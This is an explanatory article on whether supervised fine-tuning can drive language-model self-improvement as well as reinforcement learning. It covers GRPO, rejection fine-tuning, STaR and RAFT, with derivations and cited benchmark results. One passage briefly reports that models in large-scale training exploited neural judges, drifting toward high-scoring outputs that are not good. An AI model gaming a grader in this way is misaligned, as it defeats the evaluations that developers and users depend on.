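# Can supervised learning alone drive self-improvement in language models?

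## How a language model trains on its own answers

A language model is a program that takes a passage and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the computer draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a given question is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

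Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not useful. Goldberg (2023) points out that a model at this stage may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since ordinary text contains both. Further training has to fix this, and it comes in two main kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes target answers more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and changes their probabilities according to the scores. Most researchers assumed that a model could improve from its own attempts only through reinforcement learning, but some have disputed this in several studies since 2025.

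### The supervised loss, and why it looked like imitation

SFT needs a fixed set of questions, each with a target answer. Training lowers a number called the loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as the negative log-probability of the target:

loss = −log p(answer | question) = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the target. A token that the model gives a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable token adds a lot. In practice, developers report the average loss per token. According to *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a textbook, a typical loss of 2.3 means a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a typical loss of 1.8 means about 0.165. The per-token gains multiply, so a drop of 0.5 per token makes a twenty-token answer about 22,000 times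 more probable.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every target token the same weight. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms as a constant credit of 1 per token, whether the token is the key step of a proof or a filler word.

The targets have usually come from people or from a stronger model, so the field came to think of SFT as copying a teacher. Welleck's university lecture *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the model as learning to "imitate" its dataset. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) likens the method to behavioural cloning in robotics, where a robot learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek argued that copying human examples caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding better ways of reasoning that no human would use. Its researchers skipped SFT for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero,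 partly to test that idea.

The loss formula doesn't require a teacher. The target can be any text, including text the same model wrote earlier. The limit on the model's performance comes from the data people usually train on, which a developer can change without changing the loss.

### The self-improvement loop

Self-improvement here means a gain from training on the model's own outputs, without a stronger model or human-written solutions. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) use the term more loosely in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. They require only that the process run without continuous human supervision, so a loop that relies on a teacher model still counts. The narrow sense is more demanding because it excludes gains that may come only from catching up with a stronger teacher.

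DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-documented case of the loop, run with reinforcement learning. It goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each question. DeepSeek's researchers took 32 questions at a time and drew 16 answers to each, which makes 512 answers per training step. The answers to one question differ because the computer draws their tokens at random.
2. A verifier marks each finished answer right or wrong. A verifier is a program or rule. For mathematics it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a set place such as a box, with the known result. For programming problems a compiler ran the code against test cases.
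3. A training update changes the model's parameters in the light of those marks, so that right answers become more probable.
4. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle starts again. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

People still supply something: the questions, and for mathematics the final results that the verifier needs. They don't supply worked solutions, which are the expensive part. (DeepSeek also gave credit for a second, more trivial thing, putting the reasoning inside the prescribed tags.)

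A verifier of this kind is crude because it checks only the final answer. *RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward is 1 if the end of the text contains the correct solution and 0 otherwise. An answer that reaches the right number through a mistake therefore receives the full reward, as does every token in it. Some verifiers give more feedback. The one in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) returns a score and a written message, which becomes part of the prompt for the model's next attempt. DeepSeek's researchers kept to simple rules for reasoning tasks because they had seen models in large-scale training exploit neural networks used as judges, drifting towards outputs that score well without being good.

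### Success rate, pass@k, entropy and on-policy data

One measure of the loop's progress is the success rate, r, which is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. It depends on both the question and the model, and it changes during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, estimate it by counting, so two correct answers out of eight give r = 0.25.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the samples are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − r)^k, where r is the chance that a single sample is correct. A model with r = 0.25 has a pass@8 of about 90%. A model with r = 0.01 almost always fails on a single try, yet its pass@100 is about 63%. Pass@k with a large k is a rough test of whether the model can produce a right answer at all, while r measures how reliably it does so, and a training method can raise one without raising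 the other.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a single token it is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a split of 99 to 1 has an entropy of about 0.06. The loop depends on variety because when entropy is very low, the sixteen answers to a question are nearly identical, and checking all of them yields little more than checking one.

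The last distinction is between on-policy and off-policy training. Training is on-policy when it uses samples from the current model, and off-policy when it uses samples from an earlier version or another source, such as a person or a bigger model. DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and made an update on each. Only the first update was strictly on-policy, because by the second the model already differed slightly from the version that wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning methods commonly correct for this with the likelihood ratio R, the probability of an answer or token under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. R starts at 1 for each new set of answers and moves away from 1 as training updates the model.

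### What reinforcement learning does with the marks

The usual way to turn scores into an update is a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into two factors. One is the direction to move the parameters to make a given answer more probable, and the other is the answer's score. The update therefore makes the answer more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative.

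Raw marks of 1 and 0 never give a negative score. A wrong answer would get a weight of zero and simply drop out of the sum. Most methods therefore compare each reward with some baseline and call the difference the advantage. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), learns its baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets rid of that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

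advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The correct answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (*Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) also divides by the group size when computing the variance. Code that divides by seven instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, which pushes the token's probability up if the answer is correct and down if it is wrong.

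For right-or-wrong rewards, the formula depends only on r. Chen and colleagues give its value as √((1 − r)/r) for a correct answer and −√(r/(1 − r)) for a wrong one. A rare success therefore gets a large value, such as +2.65 when only one answer in eight is correct. Lambert describes a dispute over whether this is desirable, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right as well as those it nearly always gets wrong. Some researchers leave the division out.

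GRPO, too, can use wrong answers only when the same group contains a right one. Its update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses, so if all eight answers are wrong, there is no advantage and the model learns nothing. This is one reason why, as *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes, reinforcement learning often stalls on harder problems unless the model has first learned from strong demonstrations.

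### Three separate choices

*DeepSeekMath* also writes the SFT and GRPO updates in the same form, as a sum over answer tokens of a coefficient times the direction that makes each token more probable. The methods differ in where the samples come from, which samples are kept, and how the loss uses them. The table compares four methods on these three points. Two are forms of rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples answers, keeps those the verifier accepts, and fine-tunes the model on them.

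| Method | Who produces the samples | Which are kept | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, or a stronger model | All | 1 |
| RFT | The model as it was before this training | Correct ones | 1 |
| Online RFT | The current model | Correct ones | 1 |
| GRPO | The current model | All | The advantage: +1.73 or −0.58 when r = 0.25 |

Going from ordinary SFT to GRPO changes both the source of the samples and their weight in the update, but either can change without the other. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), for example, a model writes answers, judges which ones to keep without an answer key, and is then trained on those it kept.

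In the kind of self-improvement considered here, a language model writes its own answers and a verifier checks them. The question is whether training on those answers with a supervised loss is enough to improve the model, or whether a policy gradient is needed.

The common view is that self-improvement requires a policy gradient, and the usual citation is Chu and colleagues. They trained a model on a card game in which it had to combine four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and then tested it with the face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning on the old rule raised success under the new one from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was much larger in a text-based navigation task, where the models trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the share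 of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

These results can't settle the question, because the runs differed in the source of the answers as well as the loss. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model trained on its own scored attempts, while SFT used a fixed dataset. Later work suggests that the data matter a great deal. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that SFT generalised as well as reinforcement learning on Qwen models once they matched the total number of sampled answers behind each.

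A narrower argument survives this, which is that reinforcement learning can use mistakes. Goldberg wrote that supervised learning gives only positive feedback, by pairing questions with correct answers, while reinforcement learning can also signal that an answer was wrong. Goldberg drew on learning theory to explain why this should matter. A learner who sees only demonstrations can be misled if the demonstrator leaves out the example that would have ruled out a false hypothesis. A learner who can propose an answer and be told it is wrong can't be misled in that way, as long as the teacher is truthful. The SFT loss seems unable to use this negative feedback, because it can only make an answer more probable, which is undesirable when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that learning from mistakes is what matters but deny that only reinforcement learning can do it. Their method,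 Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, fits wrong answers as well as correct ones by maximum likelihood.

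## Where supervised learning ends and reinforcement learning begins

In the self-improvement loop, supervised learning and reinforcement learning are much more similar than their names suggest, as a few lines of algebra show. This matters because the question of whether a supervised loss is "enough" depends on the two being different.

### With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gradient is fine-tuning on correct answers

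Take a single question. Its success rate r is the total probability of the correct answers, and the simplest aim in reinforcement learning is to raise it. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. For any probability p, calculus gives ∇p = p ∇log p, so

∇r = Σ p(answer) ∇log p(answer), summed over the correct answers

The sum is an average over the model's own samples, in which a correct answer contributes ∇log p(answer) and a wrong answer contributes nothing. SFT takes the same step, ∇log p(answer), on a target answer. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm (1992), is therefore SFT on the correct samples, provided that the samples come from the current model. Davis and Recht (2025) write in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning for language models "looks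 like supervised learning", except that the model generates the targets.

REINFORCE and fine-tuning on correct answers still differ in how they average the gradients. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. REINFORCE adds the gradients of the two correct answers and divides by eight, while someone fine-tuning on them would more naturally divide by two. With many samples, dividing by the number of correct answers makes the step larger by a factor of 1/r, where r is the success rate. Since ∇r / r = ∇log r, the update then follows the gradient of the log success rate.

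For a single question, this only changes the step size, but across many questions it also changes how much each one counts relative to the others. A question with r = 0.01 gets a weight of 100 and one with r = 0.5 gets a weight of 2, where REINFORCE gives both a weight of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives weights of about 10 and 2. Davis and Recht show that GRPO in effect maximises the arcsine of the square root of r.

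Rejection fine-tuning can weight questions as REINFORCE does or as the logarithm does, depending on how the developer builds the dataset. Pooling every correct answer to every question gives the REINFORCE weighting, since easy questions supply more correct answers. To get the logarithm's weighting exactly, Davis and Recht would keep sampling answers to each question until a set number are correct, which takes a very long time when r is small.

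With a fixed number of samples, the extra weight on hard questions shrinks. At a success rate of r = 0.01, eight samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and the question then contributes nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the objective that averaging over correct answers optimises in this case, which gives the hard question a weight of about 7.7 instead of 100. *SERA* (2026) describes the same reduction and proposes allocating more of the samples to questions with low success rates.

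Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, or any of the other rescalings, to plain r, because a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all of them, with every answer correct. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm. It treats the reasoning as a hidden step on the way to a final answer, so r is the likelihood of the correct answer, and log r is what a supervised learner would maximise if it could. On this view, ordinary reinforcement learning is only a first-order approximation to the supervised objective. The paper's method was up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO in its use of test-time samples, so the choice of objective can matter a good deal in practice even if all the optima coincide.

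SFT can also be written as reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) rewrites SFT on a human demonstration as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 only when the model's sample matches the demonstration exactly, with each match weighted by 1/p(answer). *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also writes SFT as a policy gradient, by fixing the reward at 1 and the baseline at 0. The algebra is right, but nobody could train by waiting for exact matches, because a model would almost never reproduce a page of someone else's text by chance. Almost any training on text can be written as reinforcement learning if one may choose the reward afterwards, so these identities prove little by themselves.

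### With older samples, SFT maximises a lower bound

In practice, developers often train for many steps on one filtered batch of answers, so most of the training is off-policy. Qin and Springenberg (2025) worked out what SFT does in that situation in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They built on reward-weighted regression, an older result that researchers had used to train robots.

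Begin with the expected reward of the model in training, and use the likelihood ratio R to rewrite it as an average over answers from the sampling model:

expected reward = average of (R × reward)

This holds as long as the sampling model gives some probability to everything the trained model might write. Now, any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u, because the curve of the logarithm lies below the straight line that touches it at u = 1. Putting R in place of u gives

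expected reward ≥ average of ((1 + log R) × reward)

The sampling model's probabilities don't change during training, so log R is log p(answer) minus a constant. With rewards of 1 and 0 the wrong answers drop out, which leaves

expected reward ≥ r₀ × (average of log p(answer) over the correct answers) + constant

where r₀ is the sampling model's success rate. The only part that training can change is the average log-probability of the correct answers, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. SFT on filtered answers therefore raises a floor under the expected reward.

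Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that the two sides of u ≥ 1 + log u are equal only at u = 1, which is where R starts when the model trains on its own fresh samples. At that point the lower bound equals the expected reward and has the same gradient, so the first step of SFT is a policy gradient step. The bound then loosens as R moves away from 1. It counts an answer with R = 2 as 1.69 and one with R = 10 as 3.3. The gap can grow quickly for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more probable, R for the whole answer is about 21,000, and the bound counts it as 11.

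Qin and Springenberg show the cost with a toy problem. A player can pull a left lever, which pays out half the time, or a right lever, which always pays. The data come from someone who picks at random. If we keep only the winning pulls, the right lever appears twice as often as the left, and a model that fits them perfectly pulls right two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, up from 3/4, and there it stays, because the data never change. (A verifier that always gives the same answer the same mark doesn't create quite this problem. The levers are more like opening moves in a solution, one of which leads to a correct answer more reliably.)

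Sampling again from the improved model would help. Among its winning pulls, the right lever would outnumber the left by four to one, then by eight to one in the next round, and so on towards the optimum. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT gets a similar effect without new samples. It multiplies each kept answer's loss by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the model to its probability under the sampling model. In the toy problem, after the first round of fitting, the weights are 4/3 for the right lever and 2/3 for the left, which changes the ratio in the data from two to one to four to one, the same as resampling would have produced. A few answers can acquire very large weights and cause the model to collapse onto them, so Qin and Springenberg clip and smooth the ratios.

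Qin and Springenberg tested importance-weighted SFT on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 worked solutions. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, against 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, and 64.1% against 60.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three problems. Google's Gemini Flash wrote the solutions, so the gain isn't self-improvement. Qin and Springenberg couldn't get Gemini Flash's probabilities, so they substituted those of the model they were training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used importance-weighted SFT as a baseline and reported better results with its own method.

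Zhu and colleagues give more reason for caution about such weights. They studied Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the method from *On the Generalization of SFT*, which weights each target by its current probability. This gives a tighter bound than SFT, but targets that are already probable get more weight, which makes them more probable and raises their weight again. With 10,000 training examples per subject, the method raised one model's average on mathematics tests from 12.6% to 27.8%, while SFT raised it to 16.7%. On medical tests, it lowered another model's average from 31.4% to 29.2%, while SFT raised it to 33.4%. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model brought the medical average to 42.0%.

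### The "in name only" argument

Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO itself is a kind of supervised fine-tuning. They start from how researchers describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. Such a problem normally has states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards along the way. For example, a robot's action changes the world in ways the robot can't fully predict, and a good move may be rewarded only much later.

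For a language model answering a mathematics question, the state is the question plus the tokens so far, and an action appends one more token. Nothing outside the model affects what comes next. The only reward comes at the end, and GRPO spreads it evenly over the tokens. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the sequence of decisions amounts to a single decision, in which the model picks a whole answer from a very large set of possible answers and learns whether it was right. This is called a contextual bandit.

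Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's formula. They drop the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, because other work found that it had little effect. They also assume that the likelihood ratios stay inside a set range, since GRPO clips ratios outside it to prevent large updates. The result is a sum over answers, with each answer's ∇log p multiplied by its advantage. They call this filtered iterative SFT, extended to wrong answers.

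The description of the problem is accurate for single-turn mathematics, but the even spread of credit is a weaker objection than has been suggested. When the only reward comes at the end, every token has the same reward still to come, so a textbook policy gradient would also give all tokens equal credit. A contextual bandit is also a reinforcement learning problem, though an easy one.

The experiments replaced GRPO's varying advantages with constant weights of +0.5 for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. Other versions used only the correct or only the wrong answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two sizes of Qwen-2.5 solved.

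| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 22.67 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 78.24 | 37.73 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 55.19 | 76.87 | 42.43 | 70.82 |
| Correct answers only | 51.71 | 74.98 | 44.01 | 53.57 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.27 | 76.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 55.72 | 76.37 | 37.86 | 65.89 |

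The methods score about the same on GSM8K. Even a model that learned only what not to write came within about two points of GRPO, so a good part of the gain may come from something shallow, such as putting the answer where the verifier checks for it. The results for larger models also suggest this. DeepSeek-math-7B-Instruct, already tuned for mathematics, started at 0.07% and reached 82.4% with GRPO and 83.7% with the constant weights. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with the constant weights.

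The Countdown results are more informative. On the 1.5B model, GRPO beat the constant weights by 5.5 points, which Samineni and colleagues call slightly better. With about 1,000 test problems, chance in which problems were selected would account for a difference of about two points, so the gap between these two trained models looks real. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether it would recur if the models were trained again. On the 0.5B model, the constant weights matched GRPO, and training on correct answers alone beat both. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all three methods scored between 54.9% and 56.9%.

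Wrong answers grew longer during training with constant weights, as they did with GRPO, but not when the model trained only on correct answers. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to dividing each answer's weight by its length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one.

### What the argument leaves out

The obvious complaint is that a negative weight isn't supervision in the ordinary sense. Ordinary SFT has nothing left to do once its targets have a probability of 1. With the sign flipped, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the wrong answer goes to zero, and there is no target for the model to fit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) draws the line here. Without the wrong answers, the objective has an upper limit and amounts to fitting a definite distribution. With them, training on old samples can wreck the model. Fresh samples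 limit the damage, since a wrong answer that has become improbable stops turning up. Even so, the model has no guidance on what to write instead, which may be why training on wrong answers alone scored zero on Countdown. (Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in Negative-aware Fine-Tuning by giving wrong answers a proper likelihood to fit, and on fresh samples its gradient equals GRPO's.)

Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from a reward of 1 or 0 gives constant weights of +0.5 and −0.5. On fresh samples, leaving aside the division by length, the "supervised" method in the experiments is therefore REINFORCE with a fixed baseline. Samineni and colleagues were comparing two policy gradients, one with weights that depend on r and one without.

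They also kept most of the GRPO procedure around the loss. Their method draws new answers from the current model, corrects with likelihood ratios, clips those ratios, and discards any question whose answers are all right or all wrong. They openly describe the result as SFT with these additions, but the additions are much of what separates GRPO from what most people mean by SFT. The experiments support the narrower but still useful claim that GRPO's elaborate weighting often performs little better than a constant.

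Tool use poses a different kind of problem for the argument. When a model runs a command or opens a web page, part of what it reads next comes from outside, so the state no longer records only the model's own choices. Because the model doesn't control the replies, it can't choose a whole trajectory at once, and the single decision becomes a sequence of decisions again.

Qin and Springenberg's derivation applies here better than the bandit argument does, because it allows for an environment that responds unpredictably. The probabilities of the environment's responses appear in both the numerator and denominator of R, so they cancel. They also don't depend on the model's parameters, so they add nothing to the gradient. SFT on successful trajectories still raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Giving every step equal credit is still correct on average, but the signal becomes very noisy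 over dozens of steps.

Developers of agents seem to treat the two kinds of training as different. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, fine-tunes them on verified trajectories over several rounds, then uses reinforcement learning in live environments to get past a plateau. This switch brings fresh data as well as a new loss, so either could explain the improvement. In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues attribute SFT's failures in multi-turn settings to the data. The model meets situations that its fixed dataset doesn't cover, and its behaviour can collapse. Their remedy is again importance-weighted fine-tuning, which they propose because full online reinforcement learning takes too many resources.

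### What could count as supervised

Researchers use at least three tests for calling a method supervised, usually without saying which. The first is whether training maximises the likelihood of target text. The second is whether the data were fixed before training began. The third, and strictest, is whether the method avoids using any reward. The table applies these tests to the main methods, including preference training, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. A common version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does this with a classification loss.

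| Method | Maximises the likelihood of target text? | Data fixed in advance? | No reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RFT, one round | Yes | Yes, though the model wrote them | No |
| Online RFT | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | No | No | No |
| DPO on existing pairs | No, but it is a classifier's loss | Yes | No, if a preference counts as a reward |

Whether RFT counts as supervised or reinforcement learning depends on the test used, and the literature is divided in the same way. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, classifies repeated training on a model's own outputs as supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues define SFT as imitating experts from a fixed dataset and reinforcement learning as training on the model's own outputs, which would make online RFT reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* likewise treats ordinary SFT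 as the special case where the data don't depend on the model. The title of Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta's 2020 article, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, removes the distinction altogether and leaves finding good data as the main task.

None of the tests cleanly separates supervised learning from reinforcement learning. A test based on the loss alone would count *Q-SFT* as supervised, although it implements Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow each action. A test that bans rewards is too strict. It would exclude all of RFT, because a verifier's mark is a reward, and perhaps even SFT on human answers if an editor removed the bad ones. Qin and Springenberg treat that kind of curation as a hidden reward of 1 or 0.

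Some definitions of supervised learning settle the question before anyone runs an experiment, so they don't help a developer decide which method to run. If "supervised" means "without a reward", then supervised learning can't use a verifier, and we can only study training on unchecked answers. If it covers any weighted sum of log-probability gradients, including sums with negative weights, then GRPO is supervised and the answer is trivially yes.

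The question is substantive when "supervised" describes only the loss, so that the model is trained by maximum likelihood but with the same verifier and sampling as in reinforcement learning. Experiments can then test whether such a model matches GRPO and, if it doesn't, whether the gap comes from not training on wrong answers. They can also hold the data fixed and measure how far a model improves before it needs new samples. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments, training only on fresh correct answers comes closest to testing the effect of the loss. On Countdown, this method beat GRPO by 6 points with the smaller Qwen model but lost by 18 with the larger one.

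## Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest way to run the self-improvement loop with a supervised loss. If it matched GRPO, policy gradients and training on wrong answers would be unnecessary. It comes surprisingly close, although the versions that come closest borrow parts from reinforcement learning.

### From STaR to ReST-EM

An early version is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). They started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and put a handful of worked examples in its prompt so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. The model answered every training question once. Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and had the new model write the next round's answers, until accuracy stopped rising.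 (The worked examples mean that this isn't quite self-improvement in the narrow sense, but it is close.)

The model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so this loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. They then deleted the hint from the training example, so the model trained as if it had found the reasoning unaided. GRPO has no comparable method for a question whose answers are all wrong. However, reasoning written backwards from a known answer may justify that answer without being a sound way to reach it.

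Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, 12.5 points better than fine-tuning on the answers alone and about level with a fine-tuned model 30 times larger (73.0%). However, CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so about one in five random guesses passes the filter, along with whatever reasoning preceded it.

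RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) followed in 2023. Whereas STaR generates one answer per question by always picking the most probable token, RAFT samples several answers, ranks them by reward and keeps the best. The original version scored answers with a neural network, which gave a range of rewards to rank. With a verifier that gives only 1 or 0, ranking amounts to keeping the correct answers. RAFT also keeps training the current model, while STaR restarts from the original model each round.

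The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which emphasized variety. Its method keeps several correct solutions to the same question as long as their calculations differ, which gives a model more to learn from than repeats of the same solution. For one problem, it kept some solutions that took two steps and others that used a single equation.

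ReST-EM, which researchers at Google DeepMind published at the end of 2023, combines many samples per question with STaR's return to the original model. It beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions in mathematics and programming. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model with a hidden part, which here is the reasoning. It comes with a guarantee that is easy to state. For a single question,

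log r(new) − log r(old) ≥ average over the old model's correct answers of [log p_new(answer) − log p_old(answer)]

If SFT makes the old model's correct answers more probable on average, the success rate must rise at least in proportion. The inequality also limits how far SFT can go. Since r can't exceed 1, a question with r = 0.25 allows an average log-probability gain of at most log 4, or 1.39, summed over the whole answer. If the training loss on the sampled answers falls by more than that, the model is memorising those particular answers. This is a good reason to restart from the original model, and Zelikman and colleagues cited overfitting as their reason for doing so.

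### How close RAFT comes to GRPO

The best-known evidence for learning from successes alone comes from Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, taking 1,024 at a time and sampling four answers to each. They also tested a variant, RAFT++, which multiplies each token's contribution by the likelihood ratio R and clips the ratio, so a token stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by a set proportion (usually 20%) since the model wrote the answer. The scores below are average accuracies on three mathematics tests, with 16 answers to each problem.

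| Training | Uses wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the LLaMA model, trailing by 4.0 and 2.5 points. RAFT++, which adds GRPO's likelihood ratios and clipping, practically tied with GRPO on Qwen and came within a point on LLaMA. People often cite this paper as showing that RFT matches GRPO, but only RAFT++ came that close. Clipping seems to matter most, because RAFT with likelihood ratios and no clipping did worse than plain RAFT. RAFT++ does not use negative feedback, so its result still counts against the view that GRPO works because it learns from mistakes.

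Experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest why wrong answers add so little. Their version of REINFORCE gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. When all four answers to a question are wrong, it makes all four less likely and has no correct answer to make more likely. Leaving those questions out brought the biggest improvement of any change they tried, while dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, made little difference. They concluded that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because it skips such questions. RAFT skips them too, because it has no correct answer to keep. Xiong and colleagues also suspect that a wrong final answer is too coarse a signal, since it penalizes the sound steps along with the mistake.

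Using wrong answers as well as correct ones did help later in training. RAFT++, which uses only correct answers, at first improved faster than GRPO, which uses both, but it slowed at around the hundredth round and GRPO overtook it. The model's entropy had fallen much faster under RAFT++, and Xiong and colleagues think it had stopped producing enough different solutions to learn from. Raising the limit on how much a token's probability can rise fixed some of this without wrong answers. A 20% limit lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, which makes it hard for an unusual choice to become common. With a 28% limit, entropy fell less and RAFT++ did better late in training.

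Results are less favourable for smaller models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 grade-school problems. On five English mathematics tests, RAFT averaged 36.0% against GRPO's 37.3% on the largest model, and 19.0% against 20.1% on a Llama model. On the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, RAFT lowered the average from 19.8% to 8.7%, while GRPO raised it to 25.6%. A version of GRPO that ignored below-average answers also lowered this model's average, to 17.0%. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential.

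That conclusion looks too strong for the experiment. As they describe it, their RAFT keeps the highest-ranked answer to every question, and they gave 0.1 points for correct formatting. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, the model therefore trains on a well-formatted wrong answer. A weak model fails far more questions, so it would train on far more wrong answers. An RFT filter that accepts only correct answers would have removed them. Still, the direction of the results agrees with other work. Samineni and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone did much worse than GRPO on the larger of their two Countdown models, and GRPO also beat RFT in the controlled comparison *Is it RL or Data?* (2026).

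### Positive-Only Policy Optimization

The most ambitious claim for correct answers is that they can beat GRPO outright. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, call their method Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO). The current model writes eight answers to each question and trains on the correct ones, with a loss that has three parts:

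loss = −Σ w × log p(answer) + 0.1 × (distance from an averaged copy) − 0.01 × entropy

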